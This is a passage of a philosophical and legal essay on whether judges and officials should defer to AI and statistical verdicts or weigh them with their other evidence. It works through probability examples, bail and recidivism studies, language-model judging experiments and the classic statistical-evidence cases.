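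Grundmann expects laypeople who consult human experts to typically meet these conditions, but officials who consult machines often will not. If a fraud program has no field for an insurer's letter, its verdict does not take the letter into account, so the official may still use the letter. A forecast that judges would rule Xavier an employee in 80 cases out of 100 may concern a question on which competent judges reasonably differ. Grundmann's form of preemption therefore applies to fewer of a court's decisions than its name suggests.

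The philosopher Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds on this work to define AI preemptionism, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. Lange rejects the view and thinks users should weigh the output with their other evidence, but he explains that it appeals because some systems in narrow fields are more accurate than experts, do not tire, and give more reproducible answers. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure. That is doubtful for a commercial tool like COMPAS, whose maker decides what to predict and which scores to label as high.

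### When the judge and the machine disagree

Suppose a machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and a judge in 75 per cent. Each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, which means that the judge is no more or less likely to be wrong when the machine is. Of 1,000 cases, they would decide:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 675 | 225 |
| Machine wrong | 75 | 25 |

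The judge and the machine disagree in 300 cases, and the machine is right in 225 of these, or 75 per cent. If the judge always follows the machine, he gets 900 cases right. If he overrides it in every disagreement, he gets 750 right, the same as without it. If he overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, he gets 825 right.

The conclusion holds even if the judge's and the machine's errors are not independent. If the judge were right in every case that the machine got wrong, they would disagree in 350 cases, and the machine would be right in 250 of them, or 71 per cent. If the judge made all of the machine's mistakes and 150 others, the machine would be right in every disagreement. Whatever the pattern of errors, the machine is right in 150 more disagreements than the judge, because that is the difference between their total numbers of correct verdicts.

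A judge's feeling of certainty is not much help in deciding when to override the machine. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has suggested that a layperson could adopt an expert's opinions except when she is sure that the expert is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are quite often sure of things that are false, and that their certainty about an expert's mistake often results from their own ignorance. In the example, the judge is right in a quarter of all his disagreements with the machine. His certainty is a reason to override it only if he is right in more than half of the disagreements in which he feels certain.

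A relevant fact that the machine did not have can justify overriding it. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Suppose 50 of the 300 disagreements involve such a fact, and the judge is right in 40 of those. If he overrides the machine only in these 50 cases, he gets 930 right, which is better than either of them alone. The odds in an ordinary disagreement are three to one in favour of the machine, so the new fact must be more than three times as likely if the judge is right as if the machine is right.

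Keren accepts preemption but thinks that the track-record argument does not support it for beliefs. An investor either sells or keeps his shares, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. In the example, the judge and the machine agree in 700 cases and are right in 675 of them, or 96 per cent. Someone who believes a verdict only when both support it makes 25 mistakes in 1,000 cases and suspends judgment in 300, while someone who always follows the machine makes 100 mistakes.

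A court cannot leave a case undecided, but the burden of proof has a similar effect to suspending judgment, since a criminal court that remains in doubt must acquit. Keren also notes that the argument about the shares depends on an assumption about payoffs, such as that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and that the machine and the judge are each as accurate about guilty people as about innocent ones. If the machine's verdict is "guilty", the probability of guilt is 90 per cent. It rises to 96 per cent if the judge independently agrees and falls to 75 per cent if he disagrees. With a threshold of 91 per cent, which corresponds to Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, the court should convict only when both verdicts are "guilty".

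In a civil case the threshold is 50 per cent, so 75 per cent is enough and the court should follow the machine. The argument for always following the more accurate source is much stronger for debts and contracts than for crimes. In a criminal trial, a judge who is less accurate than the machine still adds protection for the defendant, provided the judge reaches a verdict before seeing the machine's.

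### Formulas against clinicians

Defenders of preemption have to show that machines are more accurate. Their oldest evidence comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers have compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas since the first half of the twentieth century. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 such studies, on subjects including diagnosis, success in training and criminal reoffending. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate than the experts in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65 and clearly less accurate in eight. The results did not depend on the type of expert or on how much experience they had.

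Grove and Meehl wrote in 1996 that the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They attributed them to chance and to clinicians having received more information than the formula did, as the arithmetic of disagreement would predict. But clinicians did relatively worse when they also had material from interviews. This counts against the common argument that a judge should overrule a score because he has seen the defendant in person.

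In the 65 near-ties, almost half of the studies, an institution would have gained little accuracy by following the formula, though it might have saved time and money. The formulas also predicted things that researchers could later check, which isn't possible for a verdict that a contract was unfair.

### The bail simulation

A judge who sets bail in New York has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and court records later show whether the defendant did. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on the records of several hundred thousand people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to estimate the risk of failing to appear, which was the risk that state law then told judges to consider. In a simulation, releasing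 people by these estimates reduced crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime.

The main difficulty is that the records show outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose two defendants have identical files, but one threatens in court to flee, so the judge detains him and releases the other. The program's data do not include the threat. If researchers assume that the detained man would have behaved like the released one, they will underestimate his risk and exaggerate the judge's mistake.

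Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people the lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known. They then used the program to select which of these people to jail, until the total number jailed matched that of the strict judges. The program's choices would have prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did. The judges had also released nearly half of the people the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

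This comparison is good evidence that the program ranks released defendants better than the judges do. But it can test only the effect of jailing more people. The headline figures also depend on releasing people whom the judges jailed, and how those people would have behaved can only be estimated. Judges may also have aims that the program does not account for, such as protecting a particular victim. The researchers found that violent crime fell too, and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jailing, which answers part of this concern. All of these results come from a simulation in which every judge follows the program's recommendations.

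### Where the machine is hardly better

The evidence is much weaker for COMPAS. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid 400 people online to take part in a study. Each participant read the sex, age and criminal record of 50 defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. On the same defendants, the average participant was right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS about 65 per cent. When 20 participants voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67 per cent of the time. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

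If the machine is 65 per cent accurate, the judge is 62 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, the machine would be right in only 53 per cent of their disagreements. The judge would need very little extra information to justify overriding it. Preemption gives the more accurate source complete priority however small its lead. An institution that knows only that a tool "outperforms humans" can easily mistake a lead this small for a large one.

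The result does not show that untrained people are generally as good as formulas, because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and judges almost never do. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and found that people did worse than the algorithms when they received no feedback.

Keren has a further objection that applies to tools of this quality. He imagines that Al knows he is very likely to be wrong about some question, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong. On Keren's view, Al does the best he can by adopting her answer, but he is not justified in believing it. If someone asks Al how he knows, he cannot reply that his other methods were even worse. Keren concludes that people may believe something on authority only if they are justified in thinking that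 the authority has good reasons.

Officials have to act, however, and Keren grants that doing the best one can and being justified are much more closely connected for actions. An agency that must choose which 100 files to audit can reasonably use a tool that is slightly better than chance, but that tool could not support a statement that a particular claimant committed fraud.

### Judges who disagree with each other

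Defenders of machines also argue that human judges are inconsistent. In a 1974 experiment, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York and asked what sentences they would impose. In an extortion case the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who sought asylum in the Miami immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building.

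Inconsistency limits how accurate judges can be. If two judges decide the same case differently, and the case has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree, even if no one knows the right answer to any of the cases. If the two Miami judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 per cent of them, so on average they were wrong in more than 40 per cent.

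A program that always gives the same answer to the same file removes this kind of error. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another program only to predict what the judges would do, and its predictions produced better releases than the judges' real decisions. Apparently, much of the variation in each judge's decisions around his usual pattern was noise.

Consistency is valuable to defendants, whose outcomes should not depend on which judge they get. But a program can be consistently wrong. If 20 judges each misjudge a different sort of claimant, a rejected claimant may do better before another judge on appeal, whereas a program used by all of them would reject the same claimant every time. The limit on accuracy also applies only if there is one right answer. Some of the variation in sentencing may reflect reasonable disagreement about what punishment is for, and a program that removed it would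 impose one view on everyone.

### Language models as judges

With language models, the argument now extends from forecasts to legal decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts are expected to follow. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran could not make it behave like a judge by changing its instructions.

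In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described a second experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's or country's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

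For a question governed by clear rules, this is direct evidence for following the machine. The war crimes case is harder to interpret. If a judge's only task is to apply precedent, the models were more accurate and something irrelevant swayed the judges. If judging properly includes some response to the person in the case, the models missed part of the task. Posner leans towards the second reading and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He also thinks that models learn from the official reasons in published opinions, which do not always show why judges decided as they did. The track-record argument depends on an agreed record of right and wrong answers, and his experiments provide one only where the law is settled.

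Posner expects judges to rely on AI behind the scenes but not to lose their jobs to it. Surveys he cited suggest that most federal judges already use AI tools in some way, and one appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute that such queries make judges more objective.

Arbitration, in which parties agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute, has gone further. In late 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on documents. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court who now runs the association, worked on the system, as Feiner describes in *All rise for JudgeGPT*. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

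China's courts also leave decisions to judges. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide in their place, and in 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using a system that drafts judgments for judges to check and sign. A US federal appeals court took a similar line in a February 2026 decision on Texas election law. It commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in a case, and quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (*Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

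A strict preemptionist should be uneasy about having a person review an AI system's draft awards. If the draft is right more often than the reviewer, his changes will make awards worse on average, unless he limits them to cases where he knows something the system did not. The review still has a purpose if it guards against the more harmful kind of mistake, or if the parties are entitled to have a person answer for the result.

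### Objections to preemption itself

Preemption may trap people who trust the wrong source. Lackey argues that if someone in a corrupt community lets her leader's word replace all her own reasons, she has no way to discover that he is wrong. Preemptionists reply that an authority's word replaces only her evidence about the subject, so she can still use evidence about the authority. Hexsel applies this to one of Lackey's cases, in which a gynaecologist assaults a patient and tells her that it is standard procedure. By the time he says so, she has good reason to doubt that he believes it, so his statement does not replace any of her own reasons.

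The reply also covers Petrov. He was suspicious because the alert was so clear, which was a doubt about the computer, and the small number of missiles was a reason the computer had not considered. He could have used both reasons under preemption.

Lange thinks that the problem is worse with AI, because a program does not show hesitation or doubt, and users may wrongly assume that it has already considered what they know. Complete deference would also deprive an agency of much of its evidence about the program's mistakes, which comes from officials who disagree with the program and investigate. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit and does not appeal will remain in the files as a detected fraudster, and the agency may later train the program on those files. The agency could prevent this by having investigators decide a random sample of claims without seeing the program's verdict, but it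 would then not be deferring to the program in those cases.

Preemptionists disagree about absurd verdicts. Zagzebski allows a patient to withdraw her trust in a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, just because the advice is outrageous. Grundmann objects that she would be using the very reasons that the doctor's authority has displaced, and that true expert statements, such as Einstein's about simultaneity, can also seem outrageous to laypeople. On his view, she needs a reason from outside the doctor's field. An official who sees that a program has flagged a two-year-old for hiding wages has such a reason, because he needs no expertise in fraud to know that toddlers do not earn wages. He would have no such reason if the program flagged an ordinary-looking bank account and he merely found the result hard to believe.

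Another objection is that preemption makes people give up good grounds. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it gives problematic results. The problem is clearest when someone already believes what the authority says and has a sound reason for it. Zagzebski's thesis requires that person to stop relying on the reason and believe only on the authority's word, which seems to leave them worse off. Lange adds that a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic program gives up her medical reasoning and gets no other reasoning in return.

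The usual reply is that the program's verdict already reflects the judge's reasons. This is right when both rely on the same file and the same facts. It fails when the judge's assessment is independent, because his agreement then raises the probability that the verdict is right from 90 to 96 per cent. Courts also have to give reasons, partly so that the loser can appeal. A judge who has discarded his own reasons can offer only the program's, and Posner notes that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision.

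Some philosophers deny that an AI system can deserve this deference. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich, they do allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts. Mizrahi (2025), replying to Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because nobody can hold them accountable.

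In 2026, Boisseau also criticized the comparison between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Majszak and Sartori seem right that the label makes little difference. The track-record argument works even for a thermometer, which understands nothing, and the table of disagreements would look the same whatever produced the machine's answers. Understanding matters because it may let a human expert notice that a case is unlike any she has seen. A program without that ability will process the case like the others, and its past accuracy is then a poor guide. Accountability bears mainly on whether an institution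 is entitled to act, and an agency can take responsibility for a verdict even though its software can't.

Ferrario and colleagues propose that the expert can be a person who has learned to use an AI system well, so that the two form a single "hybrid" agent. An institution that accepts this should compare the record of its officials working with the machine to the record of the machine alone. In the example, the judge and machine together make 930 correct decisions and the machine alone makes 900, but only because the judge overrides the machine in the 50 cases where he has information it lacks and defers to it in the other 250 disagreements.

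## The case for weighing the machine's verdict as one piece of evidence

Under preemption, an official who trusts a machine's verdict sets his own reasons aside. On the total evidence view he keeps them, and the verdict counts as one more reason, though it may be by far the strongest. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, takes expert witnesses as her model. Jurors often hear experts from both sides and must weigh each one's testimony with the rest of the evidence. Nobody tells them that an expert's word settles the matter, and if it did, there would be little need for jurors. Lackey thinks people should always treat experts as advisers, never as authorities.

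Lackey argues that a person may know a conclusion is true and still not be in a position to assert it. In her example, Matilda, an oncologist, is off duty when a patient's test results arrive. A competent colleague tells her that the patient has pancreatic cancer but has no time to explain, and Matilda passes the diagnosis on. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis is true, but thinks she should not flatly assert it because she cannot answer questions about it. A caseworker who signs a finding of fraud because of a program's score is in the same position, except that he may have no colleague to ask. This is a good argument against adopting verdicts wholesale where an institution owes people an explanation. It doesn't bear on accuracy, since Matilda's diagnosis is as likely to be right as her colleague's.

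Lackey also thinks that advisers are easier to choose than authorities. A layperson who cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains the matter clearly and listens well. These qualities are a poor guide with language models, because a model can write a clear and patient explanation of a wrong answer.

Other critics of preemption concede more to it. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger describes a moderate position, on which someone who is completely clueless may reasonably let a highly reliable authority replace her own reasons. He objects to making this a general rule, because authorities are not omniscient and may not have considered what a layperson knows. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight as a trainee pilot. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called the plan nonsense and told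 him to fly a different course at a lower altitude, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not know whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind his own plan.

Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that a claim is more probable given both the authority's belief and a separate good reason than given the authority's belief alone. On this argument, people who set aside their own good reasons lose some of the support for the claim.

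### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange adapts the total evidence view to AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users in some field. By default, a user should defer strongly to such a system. He should withhold or reconsider his deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has shown its reliability. An agency might have tested a fraud program on housing benefit and then run it on disability claims.
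- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, such as flagging people whose employers pay them weekly.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees, whether a person or another AI system.
- The user has evidence of his own that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an insurer's letter that explains a large deposit.

Because deference is the default in Lange's account, it is closer to preemption than it first appears. Like Lange, Grundmann lets laypeople use evidence the expert lacks and limits an expert's authority to the expert's field. An official who followed either philosopher would adopt most verdicts and depart from them in many of the same cases. Under Lange's account, however, the official would keep weighing his own reasons throughout. Lange expects this to preserve officials' skills and give them a better chance of noticing errors. Some evidence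 supports him, since *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

The conditions specify when an official should stop deferring, but not how far he should move from the system's verdict. Lange suggests that an official with new evidence either ask the system for an updated assessment or weigh his own reasoning against its conclusion. An official who asks again treats the system as one of Elga's gurus, which he can do only if it can read the letter, as a language model can.

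An official who weighs the program's verdict also needs a starting figure, and under some of the conditions there isn't one. If nobody has tested the program on disability claims, nobody knows how often its "95 per cent" is right for them. A recurring error is easier to handle if the agency has measured it. If only 70 per cent of the weekly-paid claimants with a score of 95 turn out to be fraudulent, the official can start from 70 per cent for those claimants.

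Lange admits that few current AI systems meet his requirements. Developers would have to demonstrate sustained accuracy, someone would have to keep checking it, and users would need a way to notice when a ground for doubt applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

### An alibi in odds

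Suppose a program gives a 95 per cent probability that a man committed a burglary, which is odds of 19 to 1. The man has an alibi, which the investigator judges ten times as likely if he is innocent as if he is guilty. If the program had no information about the alibi, the odds fall to 19 to 10, or about 66 per cent. If the program had already taken the alibi into account, the probability stays at 95 per cent.

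If a conviction requires a probability of 91 per cent, the court should acquit in the first case and convict in the second, although the score and the alibi are the same in both. The investigator therefore needs to know what information the program had about this man, not just what kinds of data it can use. Even that may not be enough with a language model, which may have received a 400-page file containing the alibi and given the alibi no weight. If the investigator thinks the program is as likely to have counted the alibi as not, his probability of guilt should be halfway between the two answers, at about 80 per cent.

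The figure of ten is also uncertain. If the alibi is only three times as likely from an innocent man as from a guilty one, perhaps because the witness is his brother, the probability falls from 95 to 86 per cent. If it is thirty times as likely, because a shop's camera recorded him, it falls to 39 per cent. The right ratio may also depend on why the program gave the man a high score. If it did so because he belongs to a gang whose members routinely vouch for one another, an alibi from a friend is weaker evidence than it would be for somebody else.

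Courts and officials can weigh a program's verdict more easily if the program reports a likelihood ratio. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) recommends this for human experts because the probability of guilt depends partly on non-forensic evidence, about which the experts have no special knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a program that compares faces or voices. The paper acknowledges that laypeople can find likelihood ratios hard to understand.

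If a court accepts a verdict as certain, no other evidence can change its conclusion. A probability of 100 per cent means infinite odds, which stay infinite even if contrary evidence divides them by a million. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, criticise forensic conclusions of this kind, which rest on an examiner's judgment that the findings could not have arisen in any other way. An international standard for forensic science, ISO 21043-4, now formalises such conclusions. A program that reports only "match" encourages courts to make the same mistake of treating a verdict as certain.

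### Counting the same evidence twice

If the program has already taken the alibi into account, its odds of 19 to 1 would have been 190 to 1 without it. An investigator who divides by ten again arrives at 66 per cent because he treats one alibi as if two independent witnesses had each supplied one. This double counting is the main objection to weighing an authority's judgment together with one's own reasons.

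Jäger doubts that the objection can be made precise. If someone believes a claim for a certain reason and then learns that an authority believes it partly for the same reason, she learns that the authority found the reason convincing. He does not see why she could not add this new information to the reason itself. It should indeed make her surer that the reason is a good one. But the authority's confidence figure already includes the reason's full effect, so adding the reason to that figure still counts it twice.

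Sikorski and Gebharter discuss a related problem in forensic science in *The criminalist's paradox as a counterexample to the principle of total evidence* (2025). Suppose a court puts the odds of a suspect's guilt at 1 to 100 before it hears two pieces of evidence. The DNA result is 20 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and a shoeprint is 10 times as likely. Together they raise the odds to 200 to 100, or 67 per cent. Now suppose the shoeprint program also received the DNA result and so reports 200 instead of 10. Its conclusion is better informed, but a court that does not know the program used the DNA result will multiply by 20 again and reach 4,000 to 100, or 98 per cent.

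Sikorski and Gebharter conclude that it is not always right to consider all the relevant information when making an inference. That seems correct for the people and programs that supply evidence to a court, but the court should still use all the relevant information and count each piece once. If an agency's officials will simply adopt a program's verdicts, the agency should choose a program that uses all the available information. If they will weigh the verdicts with other evidence, a program that uses less may serve them better, because they can tell what it has left out.

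### Two systems with the same mistakes

An agency may try to confirm a verdict by running a second program. Suppose two programs judge the same 1,000 claims and each is wrong on 100 of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 claims and both are right on 810, so when they agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that two companies trained the programs on the same old case files, in which investigators had wrongly recorded many honest people as fraudsters. The programs then repeat many of the same errors. If they share 80 of each program's 100 mistakes, they agree on 960 claims and are wrong about 80 of them. When they agree, the verdict is right 92 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 90 per cent that either program achieves alone. Each program's error rate is the same in both examples, so the agency can detect the overlap only by counting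 how often both programs are wrong about the same claim. Human checkers can share errors with a program too, for instance if they trained on the same files.

When two equally accurate programs disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, however many errors they share. Their verdicts cancel out, so Lange is right to tell the official to stop deferring. Preemption gives no obvious guidance here. As Lackey points out, choosing the authority with better support would mean weighing evidence.

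### Whether weighing lowers accuracy

Preemptionists reply that adding a weaker judgment to a stronger one makes the result worse. In the earlier example, the machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and the judge in 75, with independent errors. If guilt and innocence are equally common, and each is as accurate about the guilty as about the innocent, the odds that a verdict is correct are 9 to 1 for the machine's alone and 3 to 1 for the judge's alone. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 3 in the machine's favour, so a judge who weighs correctly accepts its verdict. He reaches the same 900 correct verdicts out of 1,000 as a judge who preempts, and his own opinion affects only how sure he should be.

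In practice the judge may weigh the two opinions badly. If he believes he is right 95 per cent of the time, he will give his own opinion odds of 19 to 1, side with himself in every disagreement and get only 750 cases right. He may also average the two probabilities. Suppose the odds of guilt were even at the start, the program's evidence alone would raise the probability to 95 per cent, and the judge's separate evidence alone would raise it to 60. The average is about 78 per cent. But both bodies of evidence point towards guilt, so together they should make him surer than either does alone. The correct odds are 19 times 1.5, or 28.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 97 per cent.

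Lackey also answers the track-record argument by arguing that someone could always follow the authority without discarding her own reasons, if she gave the authority's word enough weight to outweigh them every time. Hexsel replies that this may work for plain beliefs but not for percentages, because a reason with any weight must move the percentage a little. The alibi is an exception. It is strong evidence, but if the program has already counted it, an investigator can consider it fully and still stay at 95 per cent. When both parties have the same evidence and the authority assesses it better, keeping one's own reasons and discarding them lead to the same figure.

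The preemptionist reply therefore holds when the official has only the evidence the machine used and handles it less well than the machine does. It also holds when he has extra evidence but cannot judge its strength or how it relates to the machine's. It fails when he has separate evidence and a fair idea of its strength.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a result that shows how demanding this is. They consider fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more sources into a yes or a no. Any such rule that does not essentially always follow the same source will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate of them. A small example shows how this can happen. A program and an official assess 150 claims and give each a probability of fraud:

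| Program | Official | Claims | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 | 90 |
| 90 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 10 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 | 20 |

Both are calibrated, and each alone would classify 120 of the claims correctly. Following whichever is more certain would mean wrongly finding fraud in all 20 disagreements and classifying only 110 claims correctly. Averaging the two percentages produces the same 20 mistakes. An agency that had checked earlier disagreements would know that these claims are honest and would get 130 right, but it could not learn this from the percentages alone. Peng and colleagues' result suggests one safe approach, in which one source overrides the other only to correct "obvious" errors, as when an official rejects an accusation that a toddler hid wages.

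### Turning predictions into rulings

In an article hosted by the National University of Singapore, Casey and Niblett propose that judges keep the civil 50 per cent rule for predictions of facts but not for predictions of rulings. For facts, the rule applies to the probability after the court has heard all the evidence. If the recognition software gives an 80 per cent probability that the speeding car was Xavier's, the odds are 4 to 1. If Delivery Inc. then produces a parking record that is five times as likely if the car was somebody else's, the odds fall to 4 to 5, or 44 per cent. Pattie has not proved that the car was Xavier's, even though the software's figure is still 80 per cent.

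For forecasts of rulings, the 50 per cent rule would upset settlements and change how carefully people behave. Two companies with a 49 and a 51 per cent chance of being liable now have similar reasons to take care, but under the rule they would not. Casey and Niblett don't think any method of converting a forecast into a ruling is obviously correct. They mention that a judge could weigh the forecast alongside all the other information, but warn that this may do little to reduce the backlog of cases, which was a main reason for using AI. They also cite research suggesting that letting judges follow or ignore a recommendation can reinforce their own biases.

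A forecast like this is harder to weigh than a licence plate reading. The program used facts the judge already has to compute that 80 judges in 100 would find Xavier an employee, so the judge should not count those facts again. The forecast adds only information about how other judges would decide. If the question has no right answer, as Casey and Niblett hold, the forecast is not evidence about the case, though it can still matter to a judge who wants to treat similar cases alike.

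Judges who give weight to forecasts also change the data that developers use to train later programs. Suppose five of the 20 judges who would have called Xavier a contractor follow the forecast instead. In the next set of training data, 85 judges in 100 will have called him an employee, and a new program will predict 85 per cent, though nobody has found a new reason for that answer.

### What confidence adds to a verdict and an error rate

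A system's confidence sometimes adds almost nothing for an official who already knows its verdict and how often such verdicts are wrong. Suppose a laboratory reports a DNA match and says that only one unrelated person in a billion would fit the profile, but it also reports a false match once in every 1,000 tests because someone mislabels or contaminates a sample. An innocent man's chance of a reported match is then about one in 1,000. The report is therefore only about 1,000 times as likely if the sample is his as if it is not, and this would still be true if the laboratory's figure were one in a trillion. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA*, argue that even a small false-positive rate can matter a great deal. They recall that when DNA evidence was new, a number of experts testified that false positives were impossible.

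The same happens with any program that computes its confidence on the assumption that its input is correct. A fraud program might be 99.9 per cent confident in its judgement of the figures in a file, but if clerks enter one file in 50 under the wrong name, that confidence is a poor guide to whether the person named committed fraud.

Confidence adds information when verdicts with high scores are right more often than verdicts with low ones. Suppose a program has given 1,000 verdicts of fraud, and 100 were wrong. Of the 500 verdicts with high scores, 10 were wrong, and of the 500 with low scores, 90 were wrong. An official who knows only the overall error rate would put the chance of fraud at 90 per cent for every flagged claimant. With the scores, he can put it at 98 per cent for some and 82 per cent for the others.

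The difference can decide a case. Suppose a claimant produces new evidence that is ten times as likely if she is honest. If the official starts from a 90 per cent probability that she is dishonest, the new evidence lowers it to 47 per cent, and he narrowly finds in her favour under the civil standard. But the correct figure is 83 per cent if her score was high and 31 per cent if it was low. The official can make this correction only because he has a record of verdicts at each score level. The percentage on the screen just shows which part of the record applies, and the letters A and B would work equally well. Without the record, he cannot tell whether a score of 98 is worth more than a score of 82.

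## The case that no level of confidence is enough to decide against a person

An institution that follows the more accurate source, or weighs a machine's verdict with its other evidence, will decide against a person once the probability is high enough. Many lawyers and philosophers think that some kinds of evidence can never justify such a decision, however high the probability. They developed this argument in cases about crowds and buses, long before courts faced machine predictions.

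### Prison yards, gatecrashers and buses

Chiao (2023) discusses the prison-yard case in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when ninety-nine of them join a planned attack on a guard. One refuses, but no evidence shows which one. If the state prosecutes Jones, who was in the yard, the probability that he took part is 99 per cent. In a similar case, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium but only ten of them bought tickets, so the probability that John, one of the spectators, is a gatecrasher is also 99 per cent. Most people who consider these cases think that a court should convict neither man.

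Refusing to convict at a 99 per cent probability of guilt is surprising, because even Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio requires only 91 per cent. Suppose the state prosecutes a hundred prisoners, 99 of them guilty, and the evidence against each is the same. The court must either convict one innocent man or free 99 guilty ones. Convicting them all does less harm unless a wrongful conviction is at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

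In the civil version, a bus causes harm. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two kinds of evidence about whose bus it was. In one case, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts readily find against the company on the witness's word but usually refuse to do so on its market share, although the risk of error is the same.

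Courts have ruled that probability alone is not enough to decide against someone. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and did not stop. Only one company ran a line on that street, so the bus was probably its own. The philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* that the state's highest court found for the company because "mathematical chances" were not enough. Georgi Gardiner's *Legal evidence and knowledge* quotes a Maine judge who in 1902 demanded evidence "other than a majority of chances".

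Enoch and colleagues argue that calling the market share evidence about buses in general, and the witness's testimony evidence about this bus, only renames the problem. If the witness is 70 per cent reliable, about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as blue belong to somebody else, which is also a fact about a group. Chiao makes the same point about bail. A judge who detains a man because of his age, his unemployment and his manner in court is also generalising from other people, and usually nobody has tested the judge's generalisations. A machine's verdict therefore cannot be unacceptable merely because it rests on past cases. Anyone who objects to it has to identify something that the witness's evidence has and the market share lacks, and then check whether the machine's verdict has it.

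### Whether the evidence would have been different

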